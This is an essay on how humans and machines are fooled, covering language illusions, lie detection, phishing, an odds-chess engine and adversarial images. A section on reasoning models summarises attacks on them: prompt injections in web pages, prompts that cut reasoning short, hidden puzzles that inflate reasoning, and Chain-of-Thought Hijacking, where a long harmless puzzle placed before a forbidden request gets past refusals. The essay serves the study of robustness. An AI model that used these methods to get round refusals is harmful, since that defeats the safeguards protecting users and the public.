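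Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 20 faulty questions and 20 sound ones, each with "can't say" as an option. The students fell for 49% of the faulty questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of them, but also for 11% of the sound ones. Ignorance may explain part of the 49%, since a separate group could supply the correct name only 70% of the time. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the error only slightly. Other researchers have found that expertise in the subject helps.

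The third sentence is "More people have been to Russia than I have". The first half gives a number of people, but the second half gives no number to compare it with, because "than I have" can only continue "been to Russia". In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (Zhang, Wang and Shain, 2025), 494 people rated how natural such sentences sounded. The ratings were indistinguishable from those for a meaningful alternative, "Many students have been to Russia more than I have", but that alternative is clumsy, so its ratings are easy to match. People were less tolerant of versions ending in "than the teachers have", and much less tolerant of "than the teacher has".

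The last case is a grammatical slip, "The key to the cabinets are on the shelf". The verb should be "is", to agree with "key", but the plural "cabinets" comes right before it. In 1991 Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller asked speakers to complete openings like "The key to the cabinets", and some used the wrong verb form. Readers can also miss the mistake. It is the mildest of the four errors, because most completions are correct and readers who miss the slip still understand where the key is.

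### Careless reading or sensible repair

The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues developed the "good enough" account, which holds that people usually build a rough interpretation that suits their purpose and do not check every word. Moses is a biblical figure like Noah, so the question is close enough to the story people remember that they give the remembered answer. *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences* describes this shallow processing as a preference rather than a breakdown, because it is quick and usually gets the speaker's meaning right.

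The rival "noisy-channel" account takes its name from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It holds that people expect messages to contain mistakes and correct for them. The calculation is Bayes' rule again, as in the explanation of the drifting rhombus:

P(intended sentence, given the words received) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(words received, given the intended sentence).

Suppose one speaker in 1,000 would advise ignoring all head injuries. The other 999 mean "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored", but 2% of them say "too trivial to be ignored" by mistake. About 20 speakers then produce the sentence by mistake and one means it literally, so a listener who assumes a slip is right about 95% of the time. The literal meaning of the missile sentence is a common opinion, so the same reasoning favours reading it literally.

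Both accounts predict more misreading when the mistaken meaning is plausible. Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson found this across 32 sentences. A faulty sentence seemed to make more sense the more strongly people agreed with the meaning the writer presumably intended.

The noisy-channel account also predicts that misreading depends on how easily a slip could have produced the words. In experiments that Edward Gibson and colleagues published in 2013, people read sentences like "The cook baked a cake Lucy" as if the missing "for" were there about 70% of the time. They read sentences like "The girl was kicked by the ball" as the sensible version only about 5% of the time. A speaker who meant "The girl kicked the ball" would have had to add two words by accident. Both sentences describe absurd events and have an obvious sensible alternative, so plausibility cannot explain the gap.

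The account passed a similar test with the head-injury sentence. People judged it fairly likely that a hurried speaker would say "too trivial to be ignored" when meaning "so trivial as to be ignored" (5.2 out of 7). They thought the reverse slip, from "too trivial to be treated" to "so trivial as to be treated", was less likely (4.5). A separate group of 47 people misread sentences of the first kind more often, as the account predicts. However, the ratings concern only imagined slips, and Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson acknowledge that they cannot explain how the sentence's several negatives contribute.

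Zhang, Wang and Shain asked 199 people to make the Russia sentence meaningful with as few changes as possible. The most common repair was to move "more", as in "People have been to Russia more than I have". Versions that needed fewer changes also had a smaller drop in naturalness ratings (correlation 0.49). In *Comparative illusions are evidence of rational inference in language comprehension*, Zhang, Kauf and colleagues (2025) had found that people's favourite interpretation was also the one that others thought most likely to come out garbled in this way.

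Fang (2023), in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)'s Noisy-Channel Inference*, objects that the participants read isolated sentences in an experiment and had no speaker whose slips they had reason to correct. Other studies show that people make errors in reading itself, such as missing a repeated "the" or failing to notice that two words have been swapped. Some of Gibson's participants may therefore have seen a "for" that was not there, rather than inferred that the writer had omitted it.

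The Moses question gives some support to this objection. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit told some people to overlook faults and answer the gist, and others to report faults. If people normally noticed "Moses" and politely ignored it, reporting the fault should have been easier than overlooking it. It was harder, so most people probably never noticed. Defenders of the noisy-channel account can reply that the correction is unconscious, but an automatic, unconscious correction is hard to tell apart from a good shortcut. Dario Paape's 2024 study of the Russia sentence suggests that people differ. Most participants said they understood it, and some of these also marked it as incorrect, which suggests they noticed the fault and repaired it.

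If the noisy-channel account is right, these errors are reasonable guesses, as with the faint rhombus, but the guesses are good only when the odd wording is an unintended mistake. Someone drafting a contract can deliberately choose words that most readers will "correct" into the opposite of their legal meaning.

### Language models on the same sentences

In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an early type of language model, also chose the wrong verb form more often when nouns like "cabinets" came between the subject and the verb. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They counted a model as sharing an illusion if it assigned lower surprisal (a measure of how improbable text is) to the illusory sentence than to a plainly bad one. They measured surprisal over the whole sentence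 and at one critical word, which gave eight results for each illusion.

Only two of the eight results matched people's behaviour for the Russia sentences and only two for the head-injury sentences, while four matched for a third type, "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". The word "ever" needs a negative that applies to it, but "no" applies only to the villager. People accept such sentences mainly when they have to judge quickly or read one word at a time.

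Replacing "no" with "never" or "didn't" stops the sentence from misleading people, but all four models still accepted it on at least one measure. The models resisted the head-injury illusion without understanding the words, since they preferred the versions that made no sense when the sentence ended in "too trivial to not be …".

*Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans* (Cong and Rayz, 2025) gave the same questions to 24 people and to GPT-4o mini. One item was "More Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did. Who made fewer sandwiches?" On items like this, people chose the group named just before "did" 91% of the time and the model chose it 89% of the time. Hardly anyone chose "none of the above". When the sentence ended with "the American did", the figures were 93% for people and 75% for the model. Cong and Rayz interpret these answers as good-enough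 processing. But a reader who repaired the sentence to "Brazilians made sandwiches more than the Americans did" would also answer "the Americans", so the question cannot distinguish good-enough processing from repair.

Cong and Rayz also measured the probability that several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, assigned to the word "did". The models gave it a higher probability in the nonsensical plural sentence than in a correct comparison. People rate the correct comparison higher, so the models' error here was worse than people's.

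The language model research closest to the Moses question is on false presuppositions, which are mistaken assumptions in a question. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that models often fail to challenge them.

As with the famous visual illusions, a model that replies "It was Noah" may be repeating a published explanation. Cong and Rayz reduced this problem by replacing nouns with invented words such as "vun" and "kad". GPT-4o mini still rated correct comparisons highest and the singular illusions lowest, but the gap between them shrank from 0.45 to 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Memorized sentences therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though it was weak even with real nouns.

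GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, so its answers are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would respond. A fair test of the newer models would mix newly written faulty questions with sound ones. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly by treating every question as faulty.

### Machines that search for weak points

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) adapted a method from earlier work on controversial images. They searched for pairs of eight-word sentences where two of their nine language models disagreed about which sentence was more probable. They then asked 100 people which sentence they would be more likely to come across in the world.

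All the models predicted people's choices about equally well on randomly chosen pairs of sentences from Reddit, even one that only counted how often two words occur together. Their accuracy differed more on pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them. The researchers then built more extreme pairs by replacing words one at a time, lowering a sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as high as the original's under another. GPT-2 assigned a far higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw this pair judged the second sentence more likely.

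GPT-2 still matched people best overall. But when people had to choose between an ordinary sentence and an altered one to which a model assigned at least as high a probability, they usually chose the ordinary one, and every model predicted their choices less accurately than chance. The altered sentences misled the models but not people, though the method could not have exposed a human error because it treats whatever people choose as correct. A search for new sentences like Wason and Reich's would need an independent standard, such as the literal meaning.

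In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) studied how much everyday speech an attacker could make people mishear without changing the sound. They used the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. If the sound is "baa" and the lips form "vaa", many people hear "vaa" or "gaa".

The researchers identified ten vulnerable consonants, then drew 200 common words from a collection of novels. They dubbed each of the 147 words that contained a vulnerable sound over a video of someone mouthing a slightly different word. Twenty listeners misheard 10.0% of these words from the sound alone and 24.8% with the misleading video. A simple statistical model based on the sounds in each word predicted the effect fairly well for words outside its training data (correlation 0.57), so an attacker could pick out vulnerable words in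 advance.

Guan and Valiant then chose sentences from the novel *Little Women* that they expected to be vulnerable, and tested them on about 1,200 people. The error rate rose from 13.4% with the original video to 32.8% with the misleading one. It rose by more than ten percentage points for 23 sentences. These make up either 8% or 12% of the sample the sentences were chosen from, because the paper gives its size as 300 in one place and 200 in another. Both percentages are minimums, since they made videos only for the chosen sentences.

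The attack is cruder than an adversarial perturbation, since it replaces the whole picture of the speaker's mouth. It also gives the attacker little control over what people hear. People who watched the altered video of "I can't bear saints" reported hearing "I can't wear skates", "I can't hear saints" and "I can't spare sink". An attacker could use such videos to garble an emergency announcement, but would find it much harder to make everyone hear the same false instruction.

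Guan and Valiant had similar difficulty finding examples that used sound alone. In 2018 a recording of the word "Laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "Yanny". Guan and Valiant screened 5,000 computer-spoken words for others that might be misheard in this way, and found five. When 15 people listened to a slowed and filtered recording of "worlds", five heard it correctly, four heard "yikes" or something close to it, and six heard "nights" or "lights".

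## From the 1980s: whether intelligence, expertise and time to think protect

The people who misread sentences or misheard words usually had no special training and answered within seconds. In Project Alpha, two young magicians deceived trained researchers for almost two years. The magicians, Michael Edwards and Steve Shaw, approached a new laboratory for psychic research at Washington University in St. Louis in November 1979, each claiming to be a psychic. They were working with James Randi, a stage magician known for exposing fake psychics. The internal CIA memo *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983) reproduces a *Washington Post* report that the pair spent more than 120 hours in experiments there. The laboratory's director, the physicist Peter Phillips, was at one point "80 percent sure" that their powers were real.

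The tricks were simple. In one test, the staff gave Edwards pictures in stapled envelopes and left him alone to concentrate on them. He pulled out the staples, looked at the pictures and put the staples back. Once he lost a staple in the dark, so he asked to feel the envelope again, announced what was in it and tore it open himself before anyone could inspect it. The staff counted this as a success. If a test left no room for cheating, the pair could complain of "bad vibrations" and abandon it. Physicists learn to rule out faulty instruments and chance, but a person who is cheating can change tactics when the experimenter adds a control.

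Randi had repeatedly written to the laboratory to warn it and offer help. Phillips took his advice in the summer of 1981 and tightened the controls, and the psychic effects disappeared. The laboratory stopped working with the pair in 1982, and Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983. In *The Project Alpha Papers* (2015), Phillips complains that most accounts dwell on the early mistakes and ignore the later experiments, in which no fraud occurred. He also says that he and a colleague added words such as "apparently" to their first report after talking to Randi. One laboratory founded to look for psychic powers is weak evidence about scientists in general. But Phillips's intelligence had not changed between 1980 and 1982, so the warning and the stricter procedure probably made the difference.

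### Lie detection and blindness to one's own biases

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but 47% of the lies. People whose work exposes them to deception, such as police officers, judges and customs officials, were no more accurate than others.

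Most of these studies used equal numbers of lies and truths, whereas most of what people hear in daily life is true. If 5% of statements were lies, people with these detection rates would be right about 60% of the time (0.95 × 61% + 0.05 × 47%), while someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time. Trusting people by default is therefore sensible, even though it gives liars a good chance of success. A bird may do best to accept an odd-looking egg for much the same reason.

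The studies may underestimate how well people detect lies, because the participants usually watched strangers and could not check any facts. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most mentioned information from others, physical evidence or a confession. Very few had relied on how the liar behaved at the time. A detective who relies on behaviour may seldom learn for certain who was lying, and so get little feedback from years of practice.

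Expertise can help when it is closer to the task. Wincza and colleagues, who found that students often picked the wrong circle in the Ebbinghaus illusion, also tested 44 experts in reading medical images. The experts were less susceptible to three of the four illusions, including Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer. But people who resist illusions more easily might be more likely to enter that profession.

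Intelligence does not seem to help people notice their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described well-known biases to students and asked how prone they and the average student were to each. Most considered themselves less prone than average, and this "bias blind spot" was slightly larger in students with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability. Those students might have been right about themselves, so the researchers also tested them for the biases directly. Students with a smaller blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

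### Fraud and phishing

Surveys of fraud victims are hard to interpret because swindlers do not choose their targets at random. A 2006 study for the education foundation of NASD, then a regulator of American stockbrokers, found that victims of investment fraud scored higher on financial literacy than non-victims. People who understand investments are also more likely to have money to invest, to receive offers and to consider them, so the finding need not mean that knowledge makes people gullible. In reports to the Federal Trade Commission, younger adults say they lost money to fraud more often than older adults do, but older victims typically lose more.

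Phishing, in which an attacker imitates a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money, is easier to study because researchers can send everyone the same message. In a 2010 study of 1,001 people, Steve Sheng and colleagues found that those aged 18 to 25 were the most susceptible. Training reduced the number of people who gave information to fake websites by about 40%, but some of the training materials also made people avoid genuine sites. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system for eight months and found that those who received training after clicking on a simulated attack had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained colleagues. Sheng's participants knew they were taking part in a study, while the hospital staff were doing their jobs, so the hospital result is a better guide to ordinary work.

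### Numbers, politics and false news

Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that better reasoning can make people more partisan. They asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of results from an invented skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75% of the people who used the cream (223 of 298) and 84% of those who did not (107 of 128). Many people wrongly conclude that the cream works because they notice that 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

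Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In this version, both liberals and conservatives were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan argues that people accept the obvious reading if they like it and do the arithmetic only if they don't, and that doing the arithmetic helps only those who are good at it.

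Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with an analysis fixed in advance. They also found that people favoured congenial answers, but they did not find that this tendency grew steadily with numeracy. In some of their data numeracy made no difference, and in other data the bias appeared only in the most numerate people. They concluded that the evidence for Kahan's theory was weaker than researchers had thought.

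Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the false headlines favoured their own side. This is the opposite of what Kahan's theory might suggest about false news. They gave 3,446 people the test, whose questions have an attractive wrong answer. The best-known question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

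The two tasks differ, since a headline can be obviously absurd, whereas readers must do a calculation to get the right answer from Kahan's table. But if clever people generally used their ability to defend their side, they should have been better at finding reasons to believe falsehoods that suited it. The claim that intelligence makes people easier to mislead is therefore poorly supported. Intelligence seems to give modest protection against falsehoods that nobody has designed to fool intelligent people.

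The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are harder to fool than most psychologists suppose. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that humans evolved to check what others tell them against what they already believe, and to consider the speaker's competence and motives. Communication would have died out if it had usually harmed listeners. The same point is the main objection to the view of animal signals as manipulation. Mercier expects people to err mostly by rejecting too much of what they are told. He points out that propaganda and advertising usually change few minds. In 2018, for example, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that campaigning had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Mercier adds that many people who say they believe a wild rumour do not act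 as though it were true.

This is good evidence against the idea that anyone with a large audience can make people believe anything. It gives less reason to think that people can resist a skilled attacker with a single target. A campaign sends similar messages to millions of people who also hear the other side, whereas the tricksters who sold the barman a worthless ring controlled both of his witnesses. People's evolved caution is also adapted to the kinds of deception their ancestors met.

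### A chess program fitted to human mistakes

Chess is a good test of expertise because ratings measure the players' skill and a computer can check their moves for mistakes. LeelaQueenOdds is a version of the program Leela Chess Zero that starts each game without its queen, the most powerful piece, a position that loses against perfect play. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), it had played 697,911 games on the website Lichess by 6 December 2025, and in fast games a person needed to be almost an International Master to break even.

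An ordinary chess program chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. Without a queen, it therefore rates every move as losing and has little reason to prefer moves that people answer badly. To change this, the team had the handicapped network play hundreds of thousands of games against networks trained to imitate people, according to Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and a fellow developer. The handicapped side was always the same colour, so the network learned to predict strong play for one colour and human play for the other. Dezfouli and colleagues had also used an imitation of people to train the adversary in their experiments on choice.

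The team then had to change how the program looks ahead. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the older version played worse if it examined more than about 800 positions per move. The limit rose to 20,000 when the program was missing only a knight. When it calculated more, it abandoned its traps because it found good defences to them, even though a person would have missed those defences. The new method restricts what the imagined opponent can see, and it added about 150 rating points against people online.

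Those points belong to the Elo system, which predicts a player's score from the difference in ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d* / 400)),

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. An advantage of 150 points gives an expected score of 70%. The international chess federation, FIDE, normally requires a rating of 2300 for its FIDE Master title, 2400 for International Master and 2500 for Grandmaster. Lichess has its own scale, on which strong players' ratings are usually higher.

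*I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of games in which each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. The Lichess rating at which people broke even was 2767 when the program played white, and so moved first, and 2607 when it played black. Bullet games, which allow only a minute or two, were much harder for people. One probable grandmaster, with a Lichess bullet rating above 3200, scored 20%, and the best record over at least ten games was just under 35%.

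The developers estimated in April 2025 how strong a person with an extra queen had to be to score 50% at different speeds.

| Time for each player | FIDE rating needed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2850 |
| 1 minute, plus 1 second per move | 2550 |
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 2350 |
| 10 minutes | 2200 |
| 10 minutes, plus 5 seconds per move | 2150 |

The figures for ten minutes come from few games, but the extra time seems to be worth about 700 points, roughly the difference between the best player in the world and a strong club player. *some data from leelapieceodds* notes that the program always moves quickly, so a slower game helps only the person. The same analysis compares playing against the program to playing while tired, because the mistakes seem to be the player's own.

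In November 2025, 19 people in Jerusalem played 38 slow games against the program, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. In 31 of the games the program started without a rook, a smaller handicap than starting without a queen. It won 18 of these, drew eight and lost five. It scored 68% against titled players and 75% against the others, a small difference for so few games. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, while some people lost with 90 to 92%. Compared with earlier fast games against leading grandmasters, the slower pace improved human play by about 600 rating points. The usual estimate for that change of speed is 500, so extra time may help slightly more against this opponent than in ordinary chess.

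Practice against the program also helps. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost when the program gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, finished ahead 20 to 14 after losing more than he won on his first day. He said his many one-minute games against the queenless version had helped.

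Errors are easier to identify in games against LeelaQueenOdds than in the experiments on choice and framing, because a move that throws away a winning position is clearly a mistake. However, the program is far stronger than any person even without special training, so it does not win only by exploiting human weaknesses. Nor has anyone found a sequence of moves that reliably beats grandmasters. In Go, FAR AI's *Human games* describes an adversary that reliably beats KataGo, a program that normally beats the best human players. The same adversary lost to Tony Wang, a novice on the research team. People's weakness in odds chess is more gradual, and it shrinks with skill and time to think.

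### When people think again

Deliberation helps in chess partly because a player can check a move by working out the replies. It is less clear how often deliberation corrects a first impression in other tasks. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking people for two answers to the same problem. Participants gave the first answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little capacity for reasoning. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked.

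Bago and De Neys reported in 2019, from seven studies, that many people who solved the bat-and-ball problem had already given the right answer when they had to respond quickly. Most people who began with the wrong answer kept it. The traditional view is that people who solve the problem first think of the wrong answer, ten cents, and then correct themselves. Bago and De Neys had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with other reasoning problems. Good reasoners may have practised similar problems until the right answer became intuitive, so a test of quick answers can still measure past deliberation.

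Thinking again did help with false news in a study of 1,635 people by Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), which used the two-answer method. Deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. This held whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics, which is further evidence against Kahan's account. Time seems to help when people have relevant knowledge that they failed to use at first. Longer viewing may also give feedback in the visual cortex time to correct a first impression of an altered photograph, but it does not make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal.

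### More computing time for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more of them. The computing it does while answering is called inference-time compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether increasing this compute protected OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against adversarial attacks. They did not train the models on these attacks.

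In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by seven. One attack filled the passage with examples of the desired mistake. Another used a second model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. For an attack of a given size, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. In some cases it rose first, apparently because the model needed some computing to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

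More reasoning also helped the model resist instructions hidden in web pages. With enough reasoning, attempts to make it output "COMPROMISED" almost never worked in most settings. More reasoning also improved its labelling of photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255. Accuracy rose on the unaltered photographs too, so part of this gain came from better recognition in general. The alterations were not designed to fool o1, and an attack designed for o1 might have worked better.

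Zaremba and colleagues found a white-box attack harder to stop. It optimised the numbers that represent words inside the model, which an outside user cannot normally change. Longer reasoning usually made the attack less successful, but with enough unrestricted changes to these numbers it worked nearly every time.

An attacking model that rewrote requests for harmful information usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. It could remove the suspicious part of a request and ask, for instance, for a general comparison of privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues attribute its success to ambiguity, since an answer to the rewritten request may break no rule even if it helps someone with the original aim. This is a fair explanation of the score, but an attacker who obtains useful information has succeeded even if the answer was allowed. People can also follow every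 instruction carefully and still help a swindler.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much computing it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five computing levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels between were almost the same. When the testers tried successful prompts from the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the difference between the extremes is more reliable than the order of the middle levels.

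The ability to think for longer gives attackers something new to target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models reason less, after which other attacks worked better, especially on o1-mini. The haggling customer in the lost-ring trick likewise hurried the barman so that he would think less. Zaremba's group also suggested that an attacker could trap a model in useless reasoning. Abhinav Kumar and colleagues showed in *OverThink* (2025) that hiding irrelevant puzzles in a source document could make models reason many times longer than necessary, wasting time and money even though they still answered correctly.

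Long reasoning can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Jianli Zhao and colleagues put a long, harmless puzzle before a forbidden request. They reported success rates of at least 94% against four reasoning models of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They attribute this to the puzzle drawing the model's processing away from the harmful part of the request. The woman's friendliness drew the barman's attention away from the ring in a similar way.

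Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But if the attacker could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust. A model may write forbidden information in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to reveal something. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, the risk would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

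The benefit of extra computing also depends on what the model has already learned. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computing adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and proposed that it helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Light training on attacked inputs can therefore make later reasoning more useful. Similarly, Bago and De Neys found that people who reach the right answer after deliberation often had it before they deliberated.

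In 2026, Meincke and colleagues tested three newer models that all reasoned before answering, and persuasion still made them more compliant. The researchers did not compare different amounts of reasoning, so more reasoning might have reduced the effect.

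## From 2018: altered images that sway human viewers

OpenAI's reasoning models labelled altered photographs more accurately when they had more computing time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had already asked whether the kind of perturbation that misleads a classifier can also mislead people who have very little time. They knew of no earlier thorough test.

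### A sixteenth of a second

The researchers attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one it was not designed for. They put a simulated retina in front of each network, which blurred parts of the image more the further they were from the centre of gaze. This kept the attack from relying on fine detail that people could not see.

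The photographs came in three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. The attack altered each photograph so that networks would classify it as the other member of its pair, such as a cat as a dog. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is enough for people to notice and several times what most tests on networks allow.

Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random black-and-white patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons. The patterns, called masks, leave the brain less time for recurrent processing of the image, so it should work more like a standard classifier. The short exposure also made people misjudge some unaltered photographs, so a small additional effect from altering the images could show up in their error rate.

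As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise the same but destroyed its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used in the design, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers. Most people were also less accurate with the upright version: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished these data in 2023, put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

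An upright perturbation might simply hide something important, such as a cat's ears. To test this, Elsayed's group included trials in which both answers offered were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". If the perturbation only damaged the picture, people would choose its target half the time. They chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of categories. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly.

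Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fooled hurried people but not unhurried ones. Their evidence about unhurried people was thin, consisting of example pictures for readers to inspect and an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake. To explain the difference, they suggested that feedback in the brain might make unhurried people robust, or that unhurried people might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks without feedback cannot find.

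A brain-imaging experiment seemed to favour the first explanation. *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Fourteen people saw 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each and pressed a button whenever two in a row were both animate or both inanimate. They were right 97.5% of the time with unaltered pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% with two kinds of adversarial perturbation, and 99.2% with random noise. These differences could easily be due to chance.

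Han's group then measured how much the brain's responses to each pair of pictures differed, and compared the result with the same measurement in a network. The brain's responses to adversarial pictures slightly resembled the network's responses to unaltered ones, but the brain's responses to random noise did not. Han and colleagues proposed that the early visual cortex registers adversarial noise and that a later stage corrects for it.

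The experiment is weak evidence of such a correction. The attack pushed every picture toward "gibbon", and someone who mistakes a human face for a gibbon will still call it animate. One of the two attack methods also stopped as soon as a single network gave the wrong answer, and Szegedy's results with digits suggest that such minimal attacks transfer poorly. Even for unaltered pictures, the brain's responses did not significantly resemble the network's, so the recordings may have been too noisy to show much. Six years later, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) still described the effect of targeted noise on fMRI responses as unknown.

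### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, began with fooling images, which look like no particular object to people but which a network labels with confidence. AlexNet, for example, labelled one orange-yellow blob a bagel. Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labelled such images and asked them to guess the label, without a time limit. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time.

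The researchers ran eight experiments on five sets of images, and in most of them they reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance. This was 88% when people chose from 48 labels and 90% when they were simply asked what the image was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that these percentages are easy to misread as near-universal agreement with the machine.

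A person who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. The chance of no match is (47/48)⁴⁸, or 36.4%, and the chance of exactly one is 37.2%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. By this measure, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine (26.4% plus half of 37.2%). None of the 335 actual participants matched the machine on half or more of the images.

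Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people agreed with the machine.

| Images | Answers offered | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
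| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but a few images account for much of it. One pattern that the network called a chain-link fence does look like one. When people had 48 labels to choose from, their agreement with the network was no better than chance on 21 of the 48 patterns.

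Dujmović's group then changed the wrong answers. A network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since these can also contain such a curve. Across ten images with alternatives of this kind, agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% with random alternatives. Guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its label even with all 1,000 categories available.

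Random alternatives make agreement easier and hand-picked ones make it harder, so neither figure is a neutral measure. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They generated new images of coloured static, each of which a network confidently assigned to a category, and asked people which of three images matched a named category. People did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better on any single image. In a further test with 20 images that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks, agreement was below chance when the alternatives suited the picture, so fooling many networks did not make an image likely to fool people.

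Zhou and Firestone had noted that a cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier cannot make that distinction because it has to give one of its labels. Their results show that some fooling images share visible features with the objects networks label them as, but not that people mistake the images for those objects. They also doubted that people could decipher the faintest perturbations, which spread tiny changes over a whole photograph.

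### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations by showing people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For a photograph of an omelette, they asked, for instance, which version looked more like a cat. People shown a single version would normally say they saw an omelette, but they could not use the omelette to choose between two versions that both plainly showed one. The pair stayed on the screen until the person answered.

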